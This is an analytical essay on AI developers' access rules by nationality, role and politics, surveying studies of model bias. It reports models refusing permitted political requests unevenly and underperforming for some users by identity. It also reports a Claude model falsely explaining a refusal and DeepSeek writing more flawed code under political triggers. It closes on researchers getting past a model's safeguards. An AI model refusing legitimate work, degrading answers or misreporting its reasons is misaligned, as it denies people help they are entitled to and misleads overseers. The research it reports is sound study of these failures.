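Safety rules exist because of the few people who are dangerous, not the harmless majority, so it matters how many dangerous people there are. In an invented example, a developer has 20 million users, 1 million of them from country X. One in 10,000 users from X is dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 elsewhere.

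| | Users | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 1,000,000 | 100 | 999,900 |
| Everywhere else | 19,000,000 | 190 | 18,999,810 |
| Total | 20,000,000 | 290 | 19,999,710 |

Barring users from X stops 100 of the 290 dangerous users, or 34 per cent, but leaves the other 190 with their accounts and shuts out 999,900 harmless people. A user from X is ten times as likely to be dangerous as a user from elsewhere, but the chance is still only 0.01 per cent.

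A filter on requests could easily do better. If it stopped half of all dangerous users, wherever they lived, it would stop 145, and harmless users would notice it only when they asked about something sensitive. If a developer already had this filter, barring X as well would stop only 50 more dangerous users, since the filter would already have stopped the other 50 in X. The ban would still shut out all 999,900 harmless users there.

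The conclusion changes if a single success would be catastrophic. Suppose each dangerous user has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. With 290 such users, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 25 per cent. Barring X lowers it to about 17 per cent and saves 100,000 lives a year on average, which matters far more than a million chatbot accounts. The ban is therefore much better than doing nothing, but no responsible developer would accept the remaining 17 per cent risk either. A responsible developer would remove the dangerous ability for everyone, which also denies it to the other 190 dangerous users and lets people in X keep the rest of the product.

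The ban would achieve even less if disasters were easier to cause. If each dangerous user had a one in ten chance of causing one, at least one disaster a year would be almost certain with or without X.

Removing a dangerous ability for everyone works only if the developer can separate it from useful ones, which it can't do when the danger lies in ordinary programming help for a hostile army. The strongest case for barring X therefore involves state teams. Suppose 20 of the 100 dangerous users in X work for such teams, each of the 20 can do 100 times as much damage as an ordinary offender, and no other country has such teams. If an ordinary offender does one unit of damage, users in X do 2,080 units and everyone else does 190, so barring X prevents 92 per cent of the damage.

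That result assumes the ban stops professionals as reliably as amateurs. If 18 of the 20 got in anyway, through bought accounts or foreign recruits, the ban would prevent only 280 of the 2,270 units, or 12 per cent. *Carnival Booth* (2002), by Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a similar weakness in airport security. A terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights, learn which of them screening ignored, and use those members for the attack. They found that, under some conditions, profiling would catch fewer attackers than random searches. A state team could test accounts the same way, at less risk.

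Developers can also look for state-backed copying without asking about nationality. In October 2026 Anthropic described a system that detects distillation by examining what accounts request. Huxiu reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests and that Anthropic had closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of it starting. The error rate covers only false alarms, so the system may still miss many distillers. Within four hours of publication, a Chinese AI blogger pointed out that the article also told ordinary users how to avoid a ban.

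### When it is fair to judge people by their group

Barring X is an example of statistical discrimination, which means treating someone according to their group's record because assessing the person would be difficult or impossible. Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, defended much of this practice in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). At the time, American airline pilots had to retire at 60, although many could have flown safely for years more. Schauer thought such rules were reasonable when the group does carry a higher risk, even if most of its members are safe. The generalisation about X meets that standard, since its users are ten times as likely to be dangerous.

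Schauer also argued that nobody can avoid generalising, because even an official who examines one case closely relies on experience of similar cases. Identity-blind rules generalise too. A filter that refuses a novelist's question about poisons does so because a few of the people who ask such questions are poisoners. The novelist is restricted because of what strangers might do, much as the harmless users in X would be. Defenders of identity-blind rules therefore need to explain why it is better to generalise from people's requests than from their nationality.

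Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) offers one explanation. In his view, treating people as individuals means giving proper weight to the choices by which they have shaped their lives, and respecting their ability to choose for themselves. People choose what they request, but not the nationality they are born with. The Russian in New Zealand had chosen to live in another country, and a passport rule would ignore that choice in favour of a nationality he had no say in.

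The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defended a less demanding view in *We Are All Different* (2011), that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get. A developer has plenty of information about someone who has used its model every day for a year. If it closes that person's account because of their passport, it ignores better evidence. But judging people by their record means inspecting their conversations, so users who want fairer treatment may have to accept less privacy.

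Schauer thought people tend to give race and ethnicity more weight than the evidence supports, and that this can justify leaving them out of airport screening even if they have some predictive value. All passengers would then wait in longer queues. The equivalent for AI would be somewhat stricter filters for everyone instead of a ban on a few nationalities. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), put less weight on accuracy and asked whether a rule demeans people by treating them as having lower moral worth. A sanctions rule aimed at a government might pass her test more easily than a system that treats the holders of one passport as suspects.

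Supporters of access rules can reply that these objections misread their reasoning, which is about legal compulsion, not the character of Chinese or Russian users. This reply works well for Anthropic's ownership rule but is weaker for emigrants with personal accounts, because the state's hold over them varies widely. The state can put pressure on a man whose parents live in Moscow but may have little hold over one whose whole family left with him, and a passport doesn't show the difference.

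### Accounts closed after passport checks

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, and the complaints that followed show how hard it is for outsiders to tell what a developer is generalising from. Meduza reported in October that users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia had described problems similar to those of the Russian in New Zealand. One in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said that automated systems had detected many signals of usage-policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The letter did not identify a violation, and Tech Times UK notes that nobody has independently confirmed its authenticity. Another Russian could still export his old conversations but lost his appeal.

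EconoTimes reported in November that holders of Chinese passports had mixed results. One subscriber to one of Anthropic's more expensive plans passed a review but later lost access. Some of those who received new demands for identification had been paying for a year or more, and some said their programming work was interrupted.

Under Anthropic's written rules, access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale can lead to an identity check. The rules don't mention nationality, but the company's help page on identity checks doesn't rule it out as a factor. One version of the page says accounts can be banned for signing up from an unsupported location, repeatedly violating the usage policy, breaching the terms of service, or being under 18. Another says only that bans have a variety of reasons. The age rule may also produce mistakes. Huxiu describes a Chinese user who avoided detection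 for more than a year, then lost the account because the system judged the user to be a child.

A simple ban on passports from unsupported countries doesn't fit these reports, since some Chinese passports passed. Coincidence is possible, because people whose checks went smoothly had little reason to post, but several users lost access straight after uploading a Russian passport. The passport may instead add to other signs, such as an old network address in Moscow or a Russian payment card. Nationality would then count without being decisive, and no published rule would have to mention it. Only Anthropic could confirm this.

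A user's behaviour can also reveal their country. Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, published in September 2026, reported that a Singapore account was identified and closed because it was active on a Sunday that China had made a working day to lengthen a holiday. Huxiu includes the same idea in a list of jokes that Chinese users share about Claude, and warns readers not to mistake them for real cases. If Leiphone is right, the signal is crude, because it would also flag a Singaporean who happened to work that Sunday.

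Readers can't tell from the published totals whether nationality matters. Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 10.6 per cent of the number appealed. The figures are not broken down by reason or nationality, and they end before the October complaints. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. Bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but the two totals may not be comparable, because the 2025 page describes bans for breaking the usage policy, while the 2026 page also mentions the terms of service and the supported-regions policy.

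No one can work out the error rate from these figures either. The 42,000 reversals are a minimum number of mistakes, since only about one ban in 29 led to an appeal. Those who didn't appeal presumably include both fraudsters with thousands of disposable accounts and innocent people who gave up.

### Proving a role instead of a nationality

Verified-role access is the main alternative to both a nationality rule and a single rule for everyone. In the invented example, suppose 20,000 of the 20 million users gain wider access by proving that they defend computer networks. Even if dangerous people were ten times as common in this group as among all users, the group would include only about three. The hospital would get its help, and the army would have to forge or steal credentials to get the same access.

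Anthropic's version is Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and in June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. A successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each must also meet Anthropic's security requirements.

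Anthropic chooses the partners itself. It expanded the programme after working with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need these abilities, so a list of about 200 partners leaves out nearly everyone with a good claim to access. It plans to admit many more through a Cyber Verification Program, which would grant access for specific defensive tasks.

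OpenAI set out to rely less on hand-picking users. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company proposed objective criteria, identity checks and, in time, automated decisions, and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who prove more about themselves can reach higher tiers. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, the programme is now called Daybreak Access and has tiers named Blue and Red.

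In practice OpenAI still exercises a good deal of judgement. Its help page states that approval is not automatic and depends partly on the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a subjective criterion. In a forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user posted a reply from OpenAI's support staff stating that a failed verification could not be retried or appealed. OpenAI has also become more selective with its strongest tools. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, it at first offered the model to only a small number of approved customers. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that identity and professional checks won't prevent all misuse, and it also relies on its other safeguards.

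A rule based on a user's role can still exclude people by nationality if the documents used to prove that role must come from certain countries. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) describes a separate check that OpenAI introduced in 2025 for organisations that want certain advanced models. The check requires an identity document from a country where OpenAI offers its API. A user in another forum thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, asked whether a Russian document would disqualify its holder regardless of location. If it does, a Russian security engineer in Auckland with no other identity document would fail a check meant to establish that she is a real person with a real job, however good her professional references were.

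The choice of partners can also bring nationality back in. Free Press Journal names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea in the Glasswing expansion, all of them allies or partners of the United States. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, adds that the new members include Samsung and NATO. NATO's inclusion shows that military bodies can join, but whether they count as defenders evidently depends on which countries they serve. It is hard to imagine Anthropic inviting the Chinese army, even though it also has networks to defend and an attack on them might well affect 100 million people.

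OpenAI's subsidies favour Americans more openly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support around the world, with a separate programme for the United States. A week later, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* offered American public bodies free licences, half-price usage and extra help for their cyber defenders. This is easier to justify than a ban because it gives Americans more without taking anything from foreigners, although a city hospital in Nairobi still has to compete for the global money.

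Strict limits on partners can exclude people who report serious flaws. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business, privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of programs, to the American foundation that maintains it. His report helped defenders everywhere, including those in the US government. These programmes are meant to serve people in Chen's role, but Anthropic's regional and ownership rules would exclude his employer.

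The aftermath also supports the case for excluding it. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for failing to report the Log4j flaw to it promptly. An engineer in Chen's position who used Mythos to find flaws in Alibaba's products would make them safer for customers around the world. But his company would have to tell the Chinese government about those flaws, possibly before a fix was ready.

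## Political affiliation, and how models respond to a user's identity

An engineer at Alibaba may also belong to the Chinese Communist Party, which has about 100 million members. A rule that considered party membership might seem more precise than one that considered citizenship or location, because it could refuse a ruling-party official in Moscow and still admit the dissident next door. It would also avoid Eidelson's objection to judging people by nationality, since people choose their politics.

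Party membership isn't always a free choice, however. American immigration law generally denies permanent residence to members of communist or other totalitarian parties, but it excuses people who joined under compulsion, before they turned 16, or to get a job or food rations. An ambitious hospital manager in Chengdu may join the Communist Party more to advance a career than out of belief. An immigration officer can interview the manager to find out, but an AI developer can't interview millions of customers.

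### A belief that people can hide

A developer can check a user's nationality against a passport, but no document records what someone believes. To apply a safety rule based on politics, the developer could ask its customers about their views, buy data about them or let the model guess from their conversations. Someone who wanted help with an attack would lie when asked and keep politics out of the chat. The rule would mostly catch people who are open about their views, and it would give everyone else a reason to be less open.

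Beliefs also have stronger legal protection than most of the facts a developer might use. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference. The UN committee that monitors the covenant allows states to restrict speech in some circumstances, but never opinions. This covenant, too, binds only states, and domestic law does not always stop businesses from discriminating by political belief. The US federal law against discrimination in hotels and restaurants covers race, colour, religion and national origin but not politics. The District of Columbia is one of the few places in the country where the law also covers political affiliation.

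The most serious problem with a rule based on political affiliation is that the people in power could use it against their opponents. Unlike a nationality rule, which falls mainly on foreigners who can't vote in the government's elections, it can fall on the people who would vote the government out. By having its opponents refused, or just given a weaker model, a ruling party could slow their work on drafting leaflets, analysing polling data and finding precedents for a court challenge, without banning any of these activities.

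### Members of violent organisations

The best case for considering affiliation involves groups that kill people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, recruited trained chemists, made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. It had also been a political party, whose leader and 24 other members ran for parliament in 1990 and lost. If an Aum member had been able to ask a chatbot in 1993 how to scale up production of a pesticide related to sarin, the developer would have had good reason to want to know the user's affiliation.

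But membership was a poor guide to who was making sarin. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, many of whom had come for yoga and meditation, and prosecutors charged fewer than 200 of them. The dangerous members differed from the rest in what they did, such as buying chemicals by the tonne through front companies. A defender of the rule can reply that joining is also an act, and that's true when someone joins knowing that the group plans to kill and meaning to help. But then the group's politics are irrelevant, because the same reasoning applies to a member of a drug gang.

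American courts reached a similar position after years of prosecuting communists. In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the government punish membership of the Communist Party only if the member was active and intended a violent overthrow. *United States v. Robel* (1967) concerned something closer to an access rule, a federal law that barred party members from working in defence plants. Eugene Robel was a party member and a machinist at a Seattle shipyard. The court struck the law down because it also covered passive members and those who disagreed with the party's unlawful aims. It accepted that Congress could keep saboteurs out of shipyards, but required a narrower law.

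The court has been much stricter about helping an organisation. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on giving expert advice or training to foreign groups that the government lists as terrorist, even training in how to petition the United Nations peacefully. It reasoned that peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. A chatbot's answers are much like expert advice, so a developer has strong legal grounds for refusing an account that serves such a group. But the court stressed that the law did not punish people merely for belonging to a group or independently supporting its cause. Like Anthropic's ownership rule, the ban therefore depends on whom the user is working for.

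Any rule of this kind also depends on who writes the list of violent groups. The United States kept Nelson Mandela on a terrorism watch list until 2008, nine years after he stepped down as president of South Africa. A Russian court declared Alexei Navalny's political network extremist in June 2021, three months before parliamentary elections. Britain banned the protest group Palestine Action in July 2025, after activists damaged two military aircraft. By the end of the year, police had arrested more than 2,000 people, most of them for holding placards supporting the group. A developer that refused everyone "affiliated" with a listed group would have had to decide whether holding a placard counted as affiliation.

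### If the other party ran the rule

One way to test a rule about politics is to ask whether its supporters would still accept it if their opponents were in charge. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order designating antifa, a loose left-wing movement with no membership list, a domestic terrorist organisation. Canada's Liberal government had listed the far-right Proud Boys as a terrorist group in 2021. Suppose American developers had to refuse anyone affiliated with a group on the administration's list. The test for a Republican who likes the idea is whether they would still support it if a Democratic president added the Proud Boys, then armed militias, then a gun club whose members overlap with a militia's. The same test applies to a Democrat who would like to refuse people who deny election results, since a Republican president might refuse people who marched against a war.

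Both would probably reject the rule if the other applied it, because its effect depends so much on who decides what counts as affiliation. They could both accept a rule that nobody gets help planning an attack on a polling station. An unfair official could still misapply that rule, but would have to point to something the user had asked for, and the user could dispute that.

The reversal test misses some bad rules. It protects a group only if that group or its sympathisers might one day hold power. In 1954 Hubert Humphrey, a liberal Democrat, sponsored a law to outlaw the Communist Party, and the Senate passed it without a dissenting vote. Republicans and Democrats could each have trusted the other party to enforce it, because neither expected to be its target.

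Another objection is that restraint achieves nothing if the other side will discriminate anyway. That may be true of a determined government, but restraint can still delay it. If a developer has no system for sorting customers by political views, it would need time to build one before it could obey an order to refuse some of them, and staff, customers and the courts could use that time to object. With the system already in place, it could comply within a day. This is a good reason not to build one even for a purpose that seems harmless.

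A rule about political affiliation would add little. Safety restrictions already cover people planning violence, and the ownership rule can cover someone who uses an account on behalf of a ruling party's propaganda office. Nobody has given a good reason to refuse the remaining people, who hold an opinion and have asked for nothing dangerous.

### What developers promise

A model could still treat people differently because of their politics, even if no rule tells it to. The leading developers say they don't want this. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models to take an objective point of view by default, never to steer users towards the models' own agenda, and not to discriminate based on demographic details or protected traits.

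Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people across deep political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. The constitution adds that this does not justify false balance or cowardice about uncomfortable truths. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example for an app that argues one side of a debate.

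Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) that no model can fully keep such promises. Developers have to choose what a model learns from and which views count as reasonable, and even a refusal can help one side. If a model won't discuss a proposed change to abortion law, it may help people who prefer the current law. They recommended approximating neutrality, such as by presenting several reasonable views or being open about a model's leanings.

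Their argument is convincing about what a model says, but a model can still treat users equally. It can give a socialist and a conservative the same explanation of rent control, even if that explanation leans one way. Equal treatment is also easier to check, because a tester only has to change the description of the user and see whether the answer changes.

The test that Anthropic designed and published in November 2025 gives a model two requests for help on the same divisive topic, from opposing sides (for example, for and against a party's health policy), and compares how well the model engages with each. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 94 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. The test varies the request and not the user, so a model could score 97 per cent and still give better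 answers to people who say they are conservative.

### Who is asking

The clearest evidence that a model can respond to a user's politics comes from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI replaced long ago. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent the model more than 225,000 requests of kinds it sometimes refused, each after a short biography of an invented user. When the request was right-leaning, such as one for an argument against public healthcare, the model refused declared conservatives 44 per cent of the time and declared liberals 76 per cent. When it was left-leaning, the model refused conservatives 68 per cent of the time and liberals 40 per cent.

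So the model mostly refused people when they asked for something they would probably disagree with. A liberal student preparing for the conservative side of a debate would have had the most trouble. A user's stated politics made no significant difference to whether the model refused requests for dangerous or illegal information, where a supporter of affiliation rules would most want politics to matter.

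The model also responded to indirect signs of a user's politics. Li and colleagues wrote biographies for fans of every team in America's National Football League. The more conservative a team's real fans were in surveys, the more closely the model's pattern of refusals for that team matched its pattern for declared conservatives, with a moderate correlation of 0.42. The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than most other fans across all types of request. Probably no one at OpenAI wanted this, and it shows that a model can treat users differently based on their inferred politics even when no rule mentions them.

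The percentages don't reflect ordinary use, because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others. This selection raises the rates and makes differences easier to find. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each group, and some were close to caricature.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether a user's education, fluency in English and country affect the accuracy of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, so every question had a correct answer. According to Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who’s asking*, all three models were less accurate when the biography suggested little education. On the questions about misconceptions, accuracy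 also fell for users who were not native English speakers, and it fell most for non-native speakers with little education.

Of the three models, Claude 3 Opus was the most affected by the user's country. It did significantly worse on both sets of questions when the user was Iranian, even if the biography described a highly educated person, while the other two models performed almost equally well for educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Claude 3 Opus also refused nearly 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. In one case it told a less educated Russian user that it was not comfortable discussing bombs, but answered the same question correctly for a highly educated user.

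This result matters for rules about nationality because a model seems to have applied a crude, unannounced one. The rule made little sense as a safety measure, since the questions came from public tests and most had nothing to do with danger. Jad Kabbara, a co-author, suggested that training might encourage a model to withhold information from people it might misinform. That would be a misguided attempt to protect the user rather than anyone else, but the experiment can't determine the cause.

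In a later study, *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested only two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, on 2,219 sentence openings about politics, religion, race and gender. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he wrote in African American or Singaporean English, or in standard English without describing himself. For 706 of the openings, the models refused some versions and properly completed others.

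All of those refusals came from Gemma, and Qwen never refused. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to complete a sentence were refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a fairly natural reply to a fragment like "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". A count of mixed responses would also include some that differed by chance.

The remaining gap is harder to explain away because the three biographies differed by only one word. Compared with a user who said he was white, one who said he was Black was 7.5 percentage points more likely to be refused, and one who said he was Singaporean was 1.8 points less likely. Almost all of the difference disappeared when the user wrote in African American English instead of stating his race. But the versions with a biography also contained the words "I need help with this", so identity doesn't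 account for all of the difference between those versions and the plain one.

Newer results are less alarming but narrow in scope. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports no refusals in a test of mental-health questions, whether or not users stated their sexual identity, although some answers focused on it unnecessarily. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests of politics or country on the strongest models of late 2026. Until someone does, the Iranian result is evidence that such a bias can arise and go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that Claude has the bias now.

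### Whom the request concerns

A model may refuse to write a joke because of who is asking or because of the group the joke is about, and testers have to vary the user and the subject separately to tell which. If an American and a Mexican both ask for a joke about Mexicans and the model refuses only one of them, it is responding to the user. If it refuses both but writes jokes about Canadians, it is responding to the subject. Most studies vary only one of the two, but *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) describes a test that varied both, with 121 pairings of speaker and target in 80 requests to each of five models.

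Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 for insulting material about 41 groups, using the same 800 templates for each. The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender, and least often when it was American, Canadian or French. They should have refused every time, so they were protecting some nationalities better than others. These models are old, and *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that such gaps are often larger in small and regional models than in frontier ones.

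Much newer models still show these differences on political requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models in March 2026, including one made by Meta, whose content decisions the board reviews. The study asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical poem about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) don't. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones.

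The Oversight Board kept the user the same, sending every request in English from an Australian address, so no local law required the models to protect the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro still refused one flyer about him on the ground that it could not violate Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for flyers against Xi Jinping, sometimes explaining that it did not make such things about any political leader, but it made all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Claude's explanation was plainly false, and the Oversight Board points out that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause.

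Some models showed no such pattern. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused 23 per cent for permissive places and 24 per cent for restrictive ones. In contrast, Llama 4 Maverick's refusal rate rose from 0 to 30 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 16 to 59. So the gap isn't an unavoidable result of making a model safe. Figures for single models may be unreliable, because a table in the board's report contradicts its text. Several rows apparently carry the wrong model's name.

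Repressive laws can't be the whole explanation either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, a democracy with strong protection for speech, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. Perhaps it treats anything connected with China as sensitive. The test also covered only four targets in each place, and the restrictive places differ from the permissive ones in more than their laws. A flyer against a government that jails protesters may be riskier for whoever hands it out.

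Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, controlled for more of these differences. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same petition concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The models included current ones such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.8 Max. The table gives the percentage of requests in English that each group of models refused.

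| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express opinions. They refused 23.6 per cent of requests to express support for the government but 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in support of it. This fits earlier research on Chinese censors, who often left criticism online but removed posts that could bring a crowd together.

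Chinese regulations require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity, so at least some of this is probably deliberate. But Liu and colleagues say their experiment can't show why the models behave this way. Developers may have written explicit restrictions, trained the models on state media, or made them refuse broadly for fear of the regulator. Liu and colleagues also tried to show that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general, compared with other harmful topics, but the result was inconclusive, and the effect vanished when they left out two of the American models.

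The American models' 22.9 per cent also needs explaining, because no Chinese regulator oversees Anthropic or OpenAI. The models may have learned to be cautious because protesters in China face danger, or they may have picked up the caution in what others write about protest there. Either way, the result disadvantages people Anthropic says it wants to help. Its location rule denies access to a democracy activist in Shanghai. If she escapes to Sydney and gains access, an American model may still be less likely to help with her petition than with an Australian's.

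Counting refusals can also miss a problem. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the Chinese models refused outright less often but avoided the task in 23 per cent of their political answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. They redirected the user or buried the help in qualifications. Users may not recognise such answers as refusals.

A faulty answer that looks helpful would be even worse. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The American security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase about whom the code was for. Serious security flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the programs when there was no such phrase, and in 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model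 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

The refusals are strong evidence of political training, and they came from the downloaded weights, so they occur wherever the model is run. The evidence about flaws is weaker. CrowdStrike collected 250 programs for each phrase, so the Tibetan figure means about 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. The company tried 121 variations, so the worst result would look bad partly by chance, though it reports that several phrases made a statistically significant difference. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to sabotage anyone. The model may have learned to associate these groups with bad things, which may have made its code worse.

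A model's political slant can come from its owner as well as from a government. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the DeepSeek finding alongside the behaviour of Grok, whose developer is owned by Elon Musk. Customers may find an owner's politics as hard to detect in a model's work as a ruling party's.

### Language and location

People's language and network address also reveal something about them. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper presented in February 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested both. They gathered more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive statements in 13 languages, reaching eight of the models through VPNs in 12 countries. They counted both refusals and softer responses, such as evasion or heavy disclaimers, as moderation.

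Russia had the highest rate of moderation, 33.0 per cent compared with an average of 29.8. But only three of the eight online models answered from Russia, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the most heavily moderated. OpenAI's and Google's models, some of which moderated much less, were unavailable there. The Russian figure may reflect which models answered rather than how any model responds to users in Russia.

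Comparing a single model across countries avoids that problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated the same set of statements about German politics more than 50 per cent of the time when queried from India, about 35 per cent from Germany and about 29 per cent from Brazil. There is no obvious reason to moderate German politics most heavily for users in India. The researchers didn't repeat each query, so some of the difference may be random variation, but they found the gap between India and Brazil too large to be explained by chance alone. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

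Language had a clearer effect. Lipphardt and colleagues found moderation in 33.8 per cent of replies to Zulu prompts and 22.4 per cent of replies to Portuguese ones. They suspect that models are trained on little Zulu and respond cautiously when uncertainty is high. The study's broad definition of moderation inflates these figures because it includes replies that politely disagree with a hateful statement.

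Newer models refuse much less on ordinary subjects. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused 2 per cent of medical questions in Zulu and none in English, while across nine languages GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. English speakers can also be refused more often. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about social groups in English and none of the same prompts in Swahili. This is probably because developers do most of their safety training in English, so the model reacts to certain English phrases rather than their meaning. This burdens English speakers, and the model may miss real danger in other languages.

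Accuracy is becoming more even too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did at most 2.5 percentage points better in English than in Persian on 433 engineering questions, and Claude did very slightly better in Persian. This is encouraging for Iranians, but it doesn't overturn the finding that Claude 3 Opus answered English questions worse when it believed the user was Iranian. Gaps are still larger elsewhere. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 95.7 per cent of questions about American and Canadian news but only 82.0 per cent in Hindi. Nothing suggests that a safety rule caused this, and better Hindi sources might fix it.

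For many people, these differences matter less than whether they can use the model at all. Of the eight online models that Lipphardt and colleagues tried, only DeepSeek answered requests from Iran. Claude answered requests from a Russian address although Anthropic does not support Russia, so actual access did not always match the published rules.

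## A nationality rule in practice: the US order of June 2026

An access rule can also exclude far more people than it is meant to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and within hours Americans had lost access too.

### From launch to return

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that pass sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Only selected network defenders got Mythos 5. Within three days the government learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

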